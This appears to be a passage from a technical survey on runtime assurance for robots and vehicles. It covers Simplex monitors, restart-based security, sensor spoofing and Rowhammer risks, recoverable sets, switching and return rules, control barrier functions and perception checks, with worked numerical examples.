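*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) addresses the concern that a verified safe controller can still fail if the operating system or processor beneath it fails. Its architecture uses hardware and software designed together to keep the system working through such faults. A designer can apply the idea by giving the monitor and safe controller their own hardware, so that an intruder who takes over the main processor still cannot change them.

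In *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) protect a machine that has a single computer by restarting the computer from a clean copy of its software. The machine has inertia, so even an attacker with complete control of the software needs time to cause a crash. If the computer restarts before then, the safe controller can take over and recover.

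The earlier version, *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), describes the procedure. After each restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps every outside connection switched off except the sensors and actuators. During this secure interval, the safe controller steadies the machine while another program calculates when the next restart must happen. That program sends the time to a separate timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. The computer opens its other connections and starts the main controller only after the timer is set. When the time is up, the timer triggers the processor's reset pin, and no software on the computer can prevent it.

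Let $x$ be the machine's current state, $S$ the set of safe states, $R$ the recoverable set, $\delta$ the time until the restart and $T_r$ the time the reboot takes. $X$ is the set of all states in which the machine could be when the reboot finishes, if an attacker controls it from now on. The restart time is acceptable if, for some recovery time $T_\alpha$,

$$\text{Reach}_{\le \delta + T_r}(x, \text{attacker}) \subseteq S$$

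$$\text{Reach}_{\le T_\alpha}(X, \text{safe controller}) \subseteq S, \qquad \text{Reach}_{= T_\alpha}(X, \text{safe controller}) \subseteq R$$

"Reach" means every state the machine could get to in the given time. The first line requires that no attack can cause harm before the reboot finishes. The reboot time counts because the motors keep following their last command while the computer is down. The second line requires that the safe controller can then return the machine to the recoverable set without it leaving the safe states. If no restart time meets these conditions, the secure interval continues until the safe controller has moved the machine further from danger.

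Suppose the corridor rover could restart in 0.39 seconds and is 5 metres from a wall straight ahead. At 3 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 1.5 metres. The attacker could drive at full speed for the remaining 3.5 metres, or 1.17 seconds, so the restart would have to begin within 0.78 seconds. But in a two-metre corridor, the nearest side wall is at most a metre away. An attacker who could turn the rover quickly would cover 1.17 metres during the restart alone, and even an instant restart would not leave the 1.5 metres needed for braking. The rover would need a speed limit that its software cannot change.

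Abdi and colleagues tried the method on a bench-mounted model helicopter, which can crash almost immediately, and on a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30°C.

| | Model helicopter | Simulated warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Reboot time | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Average share of time the main controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

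Neither system left its safe states during the tested attacks. On the helicopter, these attacks stopped the main controller, falsified its sensor readings, or turned off the fans as soon as the secure interval ended. Under the last attack, the helicopter never hit the surface, but it spent most of its time rebooting or recovering and made no progress. The guarantee covers only safety, so an attacker can still stop the machine from doing its job.

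A restart removes an intruder but leaves the flaw that let them in. Abdi and colleagues make a repeat attack harder by changing the order in which tasks start and run. They also show that restarting at fixed times, without checking the conditions above, can make the machine less secure. If most successful attacks happen soon after start-up, frequent restarts keep returning the machine to its most vulnerable period.

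*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) compares timed restarts, restarts after a crash and switching to a safe controller within one framework. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues design controllers that keep a machine safe through restarts even when a neural network normally drives it, but their work addresses faults, not attackers. Restarting the whole computer seems a poor fit for cars, since a car at motorway speed can leave its lane in about a second. Restarting only the learned controller's partition is more practical, because the safe controller keeps running.

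### False signals that deceive both controllers

Secure boot, partitions and restarts do not help if the sensor readings are false. An attacker can transmit fake GPS signals, or send laser pulses that a lidar mistakes for reflections. The lidar then reports a false distance through its normal driver, and the monitor and the safe controller both act on it. If the false reading hides a wall, the safe controller can drive the vehicle into it while working as its developers verified. Abdi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold if someone can jam the sensors. Neither of the in-flight attacks on the Little Bird used false navigation signals.

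The usual countermeasure is to compare sensors that work on different physical principles. If an attacker controls one of three distance sensors, the middle reading still lies between those of the two uncompromised sensors or equals one of them. This protection fails if the attacker can spoof two sensors at once, which is easier when all three are lidars of the same model.

Slow changes to sensor data are harder to detect than sudden ones. Suppose a monitor compares a car's GPS speed with its wheel speed and tolerates a difference of 0.3 metres per second, since tyres slip and sensors are imprecise. An attacker who shifts the GPS position sideways by 0.2 metres per second stays under this limit but moves it 2 metres in 10 seconds, more than half a lane. A lower limit would detect the attack sooner but raise more false alarms. For collision avoidance, distances that the car measures itself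 are safer to use than a position on a map.

### Memory faults that an attacker causes

Bit flips can come from software as well as radiation. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, so the memory management unit does not stop it. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, and the flips made neural networks less accurate.

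With error correction off, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. Three related cards had between 73,000 and 378,000. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence, but it can repair only one flipped bit in each word. With it on, the A6000 still had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each one stops all work on the card until someone resets it.

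Error correction did not prevent a takeover either. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting such an error, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator rights this way.

The bit-flipping attack requires an attacker who can run programs on the graphics processor, as an intruder in the learned controller's partition can. If the graphics processor stops, the safe controller takes over. Corrupted data is more serious because it can break the separation between partitions, and the seL4 proofs don't cover this case because they assume that the hardware works correctly. Remote attestation would not help, since the bits flip after start-up.

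These results do not show that robot computers are vulnerable, because the four cards have their own GDDR6 memory, whereas the processor cores and graphics processor on a Jetson board share another type of memory. But *GPUHammer* mentions an earlier attack that also used the graphics processor and targeted the shared memory of Arm chips. On such a chip, the neighbouring rows might hold the safe controller's data. Reserving separate memory banks for the safe partition should help, because Rowhammer affects rows within the same bank, but a microcontroller with its own memory gives stronger protection.

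### When safety and security conflict

Security engineers want to fix a flaw as soon as they know about it, while safety engineers want to keep running the version they tested. Cofer and colleagues note that certification constraints often make embedded software hard to patch. If a flaw in the hypervisor becomes public, the operator may have to choose between using a machine that attackers know how to break into and grounding it until the new version has passed its tests. If the flaw is on the learned controller's side, partitioning lets engineers update Linux without changing the safe controller. Without robust partitioning, they may still have to repeat the safe controller's timing tests.

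A version counter that keeps attackers from reinstalling old software also blocks a return to the previous version, which is the safest step if an update makes the brakes respond late. A reasonable compromise is to raise the counter only after the new version has run well for some time, and to accept that attackers can reinstall the old version until then. The read-only image that Abdi and colleagues rely on is more restrictive, because neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can change it over the network.

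Security measures can also leave a machine without control. Refusing to start after a failed signature check is sensible for a parked car, but could make a drone crash if its computer restarts in flight. The drone should have a second software image, with just enough code to land, in memory that nobody can change remotely. An attacker who damages the main image could still force a landing, though probably not a crash.

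Operators also want a way to take over when everything else fails. The HACMS quadcopter had a separate hobby radio controller for this, and it communicated directly with the flight computer. The controller made the demonstration flights safer, but an attacker who could imitate it would not have needed to get past seL4.

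## When must the monitor take control away from the learned controller?

The platform can keep the monitor running on time and protect it from attackers, but the monitor still needs a rule for when to intervene. It must intervene while the safe controller can still prevent an accident, but not so early that the machine keeps braking when nothing is wrong, because its operators will then be tempted to turn the monitor off.

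### The recoverable set

If the monitor waits until the machine breaks a safety limit, such as a minimum distance to obstacles, it usually takes control too late, as Crenshaw's example of the car heading for a wall showed. Checking for a collision one time step ahead hardly helps, because a heavy machine needs many steps to stop.

The monitor should instead check whether the machine is still in the recoverable set. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set precisely. Let $S$ be the set of safe states, $\beta(x)$ the safe controller's command in state $x$, and $f(x,u)$ the state one time step after command $u$. The recoverable set $R$ is the largest set for which

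$$R \subseteq S, \qquad x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x,\beta(x)) \in R$$

Every state in $R$ is safe, and from each one the safe controller leads to another state in $R$. The machine therefore stays safe for as long as that controller runs.

If a car's safe controller can only brake, the car is recoverable when its distance to the obstacle is greater than $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the braking deceleration. At 15 m/s with a deceleration of 6 m/s², that distance is 18.75 m. A safe controller that can also steer might avoid an obstacle 12 m ahead, so the recoverable set is larger and the monitor can switch later.

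Some machines can do little to recover from an unsafe command. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, a pump that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its safe controller can only turn the pump off, because it cannot remove insulin from the body. The monitor may therefore have to reject an excessive dose while the patient's blood sugar is still normal.

### The switching condition

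Being in the recoverable set now is not enough, because the safe controller can't take over instantly. Let $\tau$ be the time until the monitor's next intervention can take effect. The learned controller may stay in control only if

$$\text{Reach}_{\le \tau}(x, \text{any command}) \subseteq S, \qquad \text{Reach}_{=\tau}(x, \text{any command}) \subseteq R$$

where "Reach" again means every state the machine could get to in the given time. Whatever the learned controller does before the next intervention, the machine must stay safe and end up recoverable. The condition for timed restarts has the same form, with the time until the restart and the reboot in place of $\tau$.

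For the braking car, suppose the learned controller accelerates at rate $a$ during the delay. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. For a car at 15 metres per second with brakes that manage 6 metres per second squared, this gives:

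| Delay | Learned controller during the delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.75 m |
| 0.35 s | Holds its speed | 24.0 m |
| 0.35 s | Accelerates at 3 m/s² | 26.9 m |
| 0.75 s | Holds its speed | 30.0 m |
| 0.75 s | Accelerates at 3 m/s² | 36.9 m |

The usual stopping-distance formula assumes constant speed. A monitor that used it here would switch 2.9 metres too late if the learned controller accelerated towards the obstacle, as a faulty or compromised one might.

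A monitor can avoid some of this pessimism if every command has to pass through it, as in the corridor rover. It can then predict the result of the one command that will be in force until its next decision, whereas a monitor that checks only the machine's state has to allow for the worst possible command. For the rover, 24.0 metres is enough if the command is to hold the present speed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases its switching rule on such a prediction, one control period ahead.

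Another shortcut is to shrink the recoverable set by a fixed margin, equal to the fastest possible change of state multiplied by the time step. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as common. In the car example, the spare distance beyond what braking needs shrinks at $v(1 + a/b)$, or at most 24.1 metres per second during the delay. Over 0.35 seconds that is 8.4 metres, so the monitor would switch at 27.2 metres, which is close to the exact answer. But if the designer used one margin for every speed up to 30 metres per second, the margin would be 15.75 metres and the monitor would switch at 34.5 metres.

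### What the delay consists of

The 0.35 seconds could be made up as follows, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The danger appears just after a scan, so the car waits for the next one and processes it | 120 ms |
| Checking | The monitor waits for its time slot and computes a response | 23 ms |
| Switching | The safe controller's command crosses the vehicle network | 7 ms |
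| Actuation | The brakes build up pressure | 200 ms |

The checking time is the worst case for the 20-millisecond schedule described earlier. Reducing it to zero would save little more than half a metre, while faster brakes could save several metres. The 26.9-metre figure is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that the car accelerates until the brakes act. If the motor stops driving the car as soon as the monitor switches, and the car coasts for the last 200 milliseconds, it needs 25.3 metres.

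Filtering out false alarms can make the delay much longer. Suppose the monitor waits for four more scans, at ten per second, before treating an obstacle as real. This adds 0.4 seconds, and the car now needs 36.9 metres, 10 metres more than before. The designer has to include that distance in the switching rule, or the filter will cause late stops. The rule also needs a separate margin for errors in the measured distance or speed.

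The car safety standard ISO 26262 uses a related quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts, and the system has to detect and react to the fault within that time. Suppose the fault is the sudden acceleration and the obstacle is 36.9 metres away. Without intervention, the car hits the obstacle after about 2.0 seconds, but the brakes have to act within 0.75 seconds. It makes more sense to measure the interval until the car leaves the recoverable set, because the time to the collision is more than twice the time available for switching.

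The monitor must also account for what could happen between its checks. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the monitor checks the state at a fixed interval $\Delta$ and switches to the safe controller if any command could take the robot out of its safe region within $2\Delta$. It uses $2\Delta$ because one interval passes before the next check, and the safe controller may need most of another to take over. In the paper's drone example, $\Delta$ is 150 milliseconds, so the monitor must account for the next 300 milliseconds.

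### Lyapunov ellipsoids

A formula is enough for a car that brakes in a straight line. For machines that steer, balance or fly, engineers have to compute the boundary of the recoverable set. The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy that always decreases while the safe controller is in control. If the machine starts in the set of states where this quantity is below some value $c$, it therefore stays in that set under the safe controller.

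For a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax$, where $A$ includes the safe controller's reactions, the function can take the form $V(x) = x^{\mathsf T} P x$. Engineers find the matrix $P$ by solving

$$A^{\mathsf T}P + PA = -Q$$

for some positive definite matrix $Q$. The states with $V(x) \le c$ form an ellipsoid, and the engineer chooses the largest $c$ for which it stays within the safety limits.

Take a robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Let $e$ be its sideways offset in metres and $w$ its sideways speed in metres per second, and suppose the safe controller applies a sideways acceleration of $-e - 2w$. With $Q$ as the identity matrix, the equation gives

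$$V = 1.5e^2 + ew + 0.5w^2$$

The ellipse $V \le 1$ just touches the limits at $e = \pm 1$. The monitor only has to compute $V$ from two measurements and compare it with 1, which takes almost no time.

But the ellipse is much smaller than the true recoverable set. When the robot is on its path ($e = 0$), the ellipse allows a sideways speed of up to 1.41 metres per second. Solving the equation of motion shows that the safe controller could recover from 2.72, almost twice as much. A different $Q$ might give a better ellipse, but the true set is not an ellipse. The pendulum in Nesti and colleagues' experiment has a boundary of this type.

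*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a more general function, called a barrier certificate, which is positive on a set of states that the system never leaves under the safe controller. This set can have other shapes. The switching rule is based on how far the function could fall within one control period.

### Reachability analysis

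Reachability analysis follows the machine's motion under the safe controller from a set of starting states instead of one. If every possible path stays within the limits and ends in a region already proved safe, engineers can add the starting set to the recoverable set.

Computers can't represent these sets exactly, so they enclose them in simpler shapes, such as boxes. Each enclosure includes some states that the machine can't reach. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess grows. This growth is called the wrapping effect. If the enlarged set stays within the limits, so does the machine, but the analysis will reject many starting states that the safe controller could handle.

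*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) combines the two methods for a parcel robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The paper first proves that a small ellipse around the path is safe. It then divides the remaining states into cells and uses reachability analysis to test whether the safe controller brings the robot from each cell into the ellipse. It splits any cell that fails and tests the smaller cells. This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the safe controller, but the robot only has to look up the stored cells. Over 81,749 control cycles, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. The maximum is well within the robot's 50-millisecond period, but it is only the longest time observed, so a designer would still have to establish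 a worst-case bound.

### Black-Box Simplex and the stored backup plan

Both of these methods require a safe controller that engineers can verify in advance, which is hard to provide for a group of aircraft that have to avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their monitor always stores a complete backup plan that it has already checked, and the following happens in every cycle:

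1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, which may also be unverified, extends this command into a full plan that ends in a state where the machine can remain safely forever, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe to the end, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
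4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command. When only one command is left, the machine repeats it.

Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second with a cycle of 0.1 seconds, and its brakes again manage 6 metres per second squared. Ignoring other delays, holding speed for one cycle and then braking to a stop takes 1.5 metres plus 18.75 metres, or 20.25 metres in total. The monitor accepts such plans until the obstacle is less than 20.25 metres away, then rejects the next one. Only the braking commands of the last accepted plan are then left. The obstacle was at least 20.25 metres away when the monitor accepted that plan, and the car has since moved 1.5 metres, so it still has at least the 18.75 metres it needs to stop.

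The proof generalises this example by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan. In each cycle, the monitor either replaces it with another safe plan or keeps the rest of the old one, which is also safe. A safe plan is therefore always available, whatever either controller does. The proof holds only if the monitor, its model of the machine and the first plan are correct.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighters that started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The second controller was a set of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft flew with the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. With the stored plans and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest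 distance was 1,602 feet.

The method also intervened less. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the version with stored plans let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended straight lines. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, six inches above the limit. Such a small margin was possible only because the checks used the same model as the simulated aircraft, and in real flight wind alone could eliminate it.

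Computing time may be the bigger obstacle. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop, and the controllers made a decision every 2 seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe if the check ran late, but the learned controller would then rarely be in control. The check is much faster for simpler machines. It took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with linear equations of motion, even with disturbances included.

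### Returning control

In the original Simplex architecture, a rejected controller stayed disconnected until a person turned it back on. That suits new factory software, but an autonomous machine would have to stop its work every time the monitor intervened.

The monitor should not return control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds. Suppose the safe controller has stopped the car 2 metres from an obstacle. At a standstill, the car needs only about 0.28 metres of clearance to be recoverable, even if the learned controller accelerates for the full 0.35 seconds. The monitor would return control, the learned controller would drive forward, and the monitor would stop the car again a little closer to the obstacle. The car would creep up to the obstacle in a series of jerks, though it would never hit it.

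Hysteresis prevents this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, the monitor takes control of a rover moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The monitor returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, whatever the rover's speed. A rover standing in front of an obstacle would never meet this condition, so the safe controller turns it to a random safe heading and drives it until every obstacle is far enough away.

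Phan and colleagues also describe a rule that simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it if the monitor would not intervene. This rule is less cautious than SOTER's, which requires the machine to remain safe under any command. The return rule does not affect safety as long as the monitor keeps checking every command afterwards, but it affects how often control switches back and forth.

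A dwell time is a minimum period that the safe controller stays in control. It limits wear on the motors and helps keep the machine stable. Two controllers that are each stable alone can make the machine unstable if control alternates between them quickly, because each switch may add more energy than the active controller has time to remove. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* therefore requires the machine to settle under the safe controller before the learned one gets control back.

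A fixed dwell time must be long enough for the slowest recovery, so it is too long for the others. Jäger and colleagues instead return control to the learned controller when the robot enters the small ellipse around its path. They also tried requiring the robot to reach 80% or 90% of the ellipse's threshold value, but this made no consistent difference in simulation, probably because their recoverable set extends well beyond the ellipse.

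Even a good return rule can't prevent frequent interventions if the learned controller's goal conflicts with the limit. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) simulated two connected water tanks and a controller that always tried to add water. Once the tanks were nearly full, control alternated rapidly between this controller and the safe one, which had to keep closing the valve. Hysteresis would have slowed the alternation but not ended it.

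### Neural Simplex and retraining

Phan and colleagues introduced the Neural Simplex architecture, which retrains the learned controller to reduce the number of interventions. While the safe controller is in control, the neural network continues to compute commands, but the machine does not execute them. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and a training program uses the results to update the network. Commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set receive a large penalty.

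In the rover experiment, the monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a command that would have triggered the monitor | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 22 |

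Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped much less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the network had handled badly. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Retraining improved the artificial pancreas even more. Its network produced unrecoverable doses in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards, but Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained it at first.

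The experiments also show that the network has to learn from its rejected commands. Some networks trained on a simulated pendulum in the usual way for a protected system, where a safe command replaces each unrecoverable one and only the safe command is used as a training example. When these networks were tested without the protection, all 1,000 runs included an unrecoverable command. Networks penalized for such commands issued none. A controller that has always trained behind a monitor may therefore be much less safe than its record suggests.

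The monitor's guarantee does not depend on the network, so retraining does not weaken it. But after retraining, the machine no longer runs the network its engineers tested, which could affect anything the monitor does not check.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes both Simplex and safety filters as forms of runtime assurance. Simplex replaces the learned controller's command $u_{\text{des}}$ completely, while a safety filter changes it as little as possible. The filter chooses the allowed command $u$ that minimises $\lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert$ while keeping the machine safe.

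The filter usually enforces safety with a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the filter allows only commands for which

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine never crosses it. For $h$ to be a valid control barrier function, at least one command within the machine's physical limits must satisfy this condition in every state of the set.

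Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall, has to stay 0.5 metres away from it and takes speed commands. If $d$ is its distance to the wall, then $h = d - 0.5$ and $\dot{h} = -v$, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \gamma\,(d - 0.5)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 3 metres per second when it is 3.5 metres from the wall, and up to 1 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres, the filter reduces a network command of 2 metres per second to 1 and leaves a command of 0.6 unchanged.

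This example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Following the limit requires a deceleration of $\gamma v$, which is 3 metres per second squared at top speed, the same figure the restart example assumed for the corridor rover's brakes. With $\gamma = 2$, the filter would let the robot drive faster near the wall, but the robot would need brakes twice as strong. Without them, no allowed command satisfies the condition and the guarantee is lost.

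For the car, the barrier function can include braking. Let $h = d - v^2/2b$, the spare distance beyond what braking needs. The condition then limits the acceleration $u$ to

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 15 metres per second and 30 metres from the obstacle, with $\gamma = 1$, the filter brakes gently at 1.5 metres per second squared. A switching monitor does nothing until the distance falls to 26.9 metres, then brakes fully at 6 metres per second squared. Passengers would probably prefer the filter, but it intervenes earlier. The filter's formula also ignores the 0.35-second delay, so a real filter would have to predict the vehicle's state when the command takes effect.

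Filters are harder to run on time. If the command affects the motion linearly, finding the smallest change to it is a simple optimisation problem. Jäger and colleagues point out that the computing time is hard to bound for other machines, and that conflicting constraints can leave the problem without a solution. Constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited motors and brakes is an open problem. Near the boundary, small fluctuations in the measured state can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, so filters can alternate rapidly, just as switching can. Black-Box Simplex avoids the risk of a failed optimisation because it already has a checked plan.

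Another alternative is blending, which gradually increases the safe controller's share of the command as danger grows. But mixing two good commands can produce a bad one. For example, averaging the two plans for passing the box in the road, one on each side, could steer the vehicle into it. Jäger and colleagues consider blended controllers difficult to verify for this reason.

### When the model is wrong

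All of these methods use equations that describe how the machine moves. Jäger and colleagues measured how much errors in such equations matter. Their model assumes that the robot reaches its commanded speed and turning rate at once. In a simulation with exactly those equations, predicting one 50-millisecond step ahead was enough to keep the robot within the 1-metre limit. Across 4,000 runs with deliberately reversed steering commands, it never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path.

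They then injected faults on the real robot while it drove in circles at 1 metre per second. Some tests used one safe controller, and others let the monitor choose between a faster safe controller and a slower one with a larger recoverable set.

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation with one safe controller | Largest deviation with two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
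| 250 ms | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 500 ms | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 750 ms | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof still held for the equations, but they left out wheel slip and motor delay. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier, which left a margin for these effects. A more realistic simulator had suggested that 500 milliseconds would be enough, but it was slightly too short. Jäger and colleagues found the safe value by trial on one robot at one speed, so it lacks the certainty of the original proof.

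Another test used a neural network that had learned to drive from human examples, with a prediction horizon of 600 milliseconds. On an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the monitor intervened briefly about once per run. There were only three runs, so the result mainly shows that the monitor doesn't have to interfere much with a reasonably good controller.

### Extending the recoverable set at run time

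Ellipses, enclosing boxes and larger margins for model error all make the monitor more conservative. Two recent projects aim to reduce this conservatism while the machine operates.

A recoverable set that must hold for every bend is small, because a robot recovers differently on a left bend than on a right one. Jäger and colleagues instead compute and store a separate set for each range of curvature. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot will meet while it recovers and accepts only states that belong to all the corresponding sets. On a gentle bend, this allows many states that the general set excludes. The guarantee now depends on the curvature estimate, which the robot calculates from nearby points on its planned path. Using many points can hide a sharp bend, while using few makes the estimate sensitive to noise and causes needless interventions.

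Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the recoverable set. When the learned controller proposes a command that would lead outside the set, a program checks whether the safe controller could handle the new state. If so, the program adds that state, and every state reachable from it, to the set. If not, it searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set, and adds this "patch" to the safe controller.

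In the simplest example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, but the first proof covers only −1 to 2. When the learned controller tries to reach 4, the program finds that the safe controller can handle that value and adds it to the proven set. At 6, the safe controller would let the quantity rise past the limit, so the program adds a patch of two "down" commands that bring it back to 4. After another repair, the set reaches 8.

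Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The first lap needed many new proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each. Checking a command took about 10 milliseconds, and a new proof took less than a second. A car at 15 metres per second could travel several metres in that time, so the safe controller would have to drive until the proof finished. Trying to prove larger regions at once reduced the number of proofs but made more of them fail. When they quadrupled the region size, successful extensions fell from 2,945 to 803 and interventions rose from 123 to 268.

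Repairs are too slow for a moving car. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 on Silverstone. The car model was also very simple and let speed change instantly, so these recoverable sets would be far too large for a real car. A safe controller that acquires new commands during operation also differs from the one its engineers reviewed. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making the repairs in a simulator before deployment, which would also let engineers review the finished controller.

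## What can a runtime monitor detect, and how often is it wrong?

The switching condition compares the machine's state with the recoverable set, so it is only as reliable as the monitor's information about that state. A monitor can check rules about values from simple instruments almost without error, such as speed from a wheel sensor or whether a radio receiver has a signal. Detecting whether a pedestrian is ahead is much harder, because no instrument measures that directly.

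### Turning a written rule into a timer

Suppose the requirements for a delivery robot include the rule "after a lost signal, speed falls below 2 m/s within 3 seconds". Engineers can write this in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{lost} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\,(v < 2)\big)$$

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 3 seconds".

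A program could check the rule by recording the whole trip and searching the record, but the record would keep growing. A monitor that runs ten times a second could instead remember the last 30 moments and whether each still needs a slowdown. Even this is more than it needs. As soon as the speed drops below 2 metres per second, the rule holds for all of the waiting moments at once, so only the oldest one matters. A single timer is therefore enough:

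1. If the speed is below 2 metres per second, stop the timer and set it to zero.
2. Otherwise, if the signal is lost and the timer is not running, start it.
3. If the timer passes 3 seconds, raise an alarm.

Monitoring this rule takes a few bytes of memory, however long the trip lasts. The monitor can detect a violation because the rule has a deadline. No monitor could detect a violation of "the robot eventually slows down", because the robot might still slow down later.

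Writing the rule formally also exposes gaps in the English version. If the signal comes back after one second, the formula still requires the robot to slow down by the original deadline. A dip to 1.9 metres per second for a tenth of a second satisfies the formula, even if the robot then speeds up again. The engineer may want neither behaviour and would then have to change the formula.

An alarm after 3 seconds also comes too late to enforce the rule. A robot travelling at 8 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 2 seconds to slow to 2 metres per second, so the safe controller would have to start braking within 1 second of the signal loss.

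Several tools generate such monitors automatically. NASA's Copilot translates rules into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. R2U2 and RTLola can also put the monitor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. In 2020, RTLola's developers and the German Aerospace Center reported building an FPGA monitor for the centre's ARTIS unmanned aircraft. The monitor ran on its own chip, so it required extra hardware but took no computing time from the flight software.

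### Four ways to check perception

A runtime monitor cannot reliably enforce the rule "brake for pedestrians", because its pedestrian detections come from the neural network it is supposed to check. It has to look for indirect signs that the network has made a mistake.

| Check | Warning sign | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | The network gives several answers similar probabilities, or repeated runs disagree | Confident mistakes |
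| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The image, or the network's internal response to it, is unlike the training data | Mistakes on ordinary-looking images |
| Cross-check between sensors | The lidar measures an object where the camera network reports none | Objects that both sensors miss, for example in fog |
| Physical plausibility | A detected car moves 10 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart | Steady mistakes, such as a pedestrian who never appears in the output |

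Plausibility checks take little computation and are easy to explain. For example, a monitor can reject position readings that show a car moving 10 metres in a tenth of a second, because the car would have to be travelling at 360 km/h. Cross-checks between sensors can catch more, but the designer has to decide what the machine does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the machine brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles and brakes in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 2% of obstacles and brakes in 0.01% of empty scenes.

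A monitor can also examine what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that EASA's guidance covers monitoring of the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation, but finds established methods only for the first two. It proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features the network normally relies on are absent, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. Zheng and colleagues similarly want perception software to report "unknown" when its operating assumptions no longer hold, so that later components don't use a guess as if it were fact.

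### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

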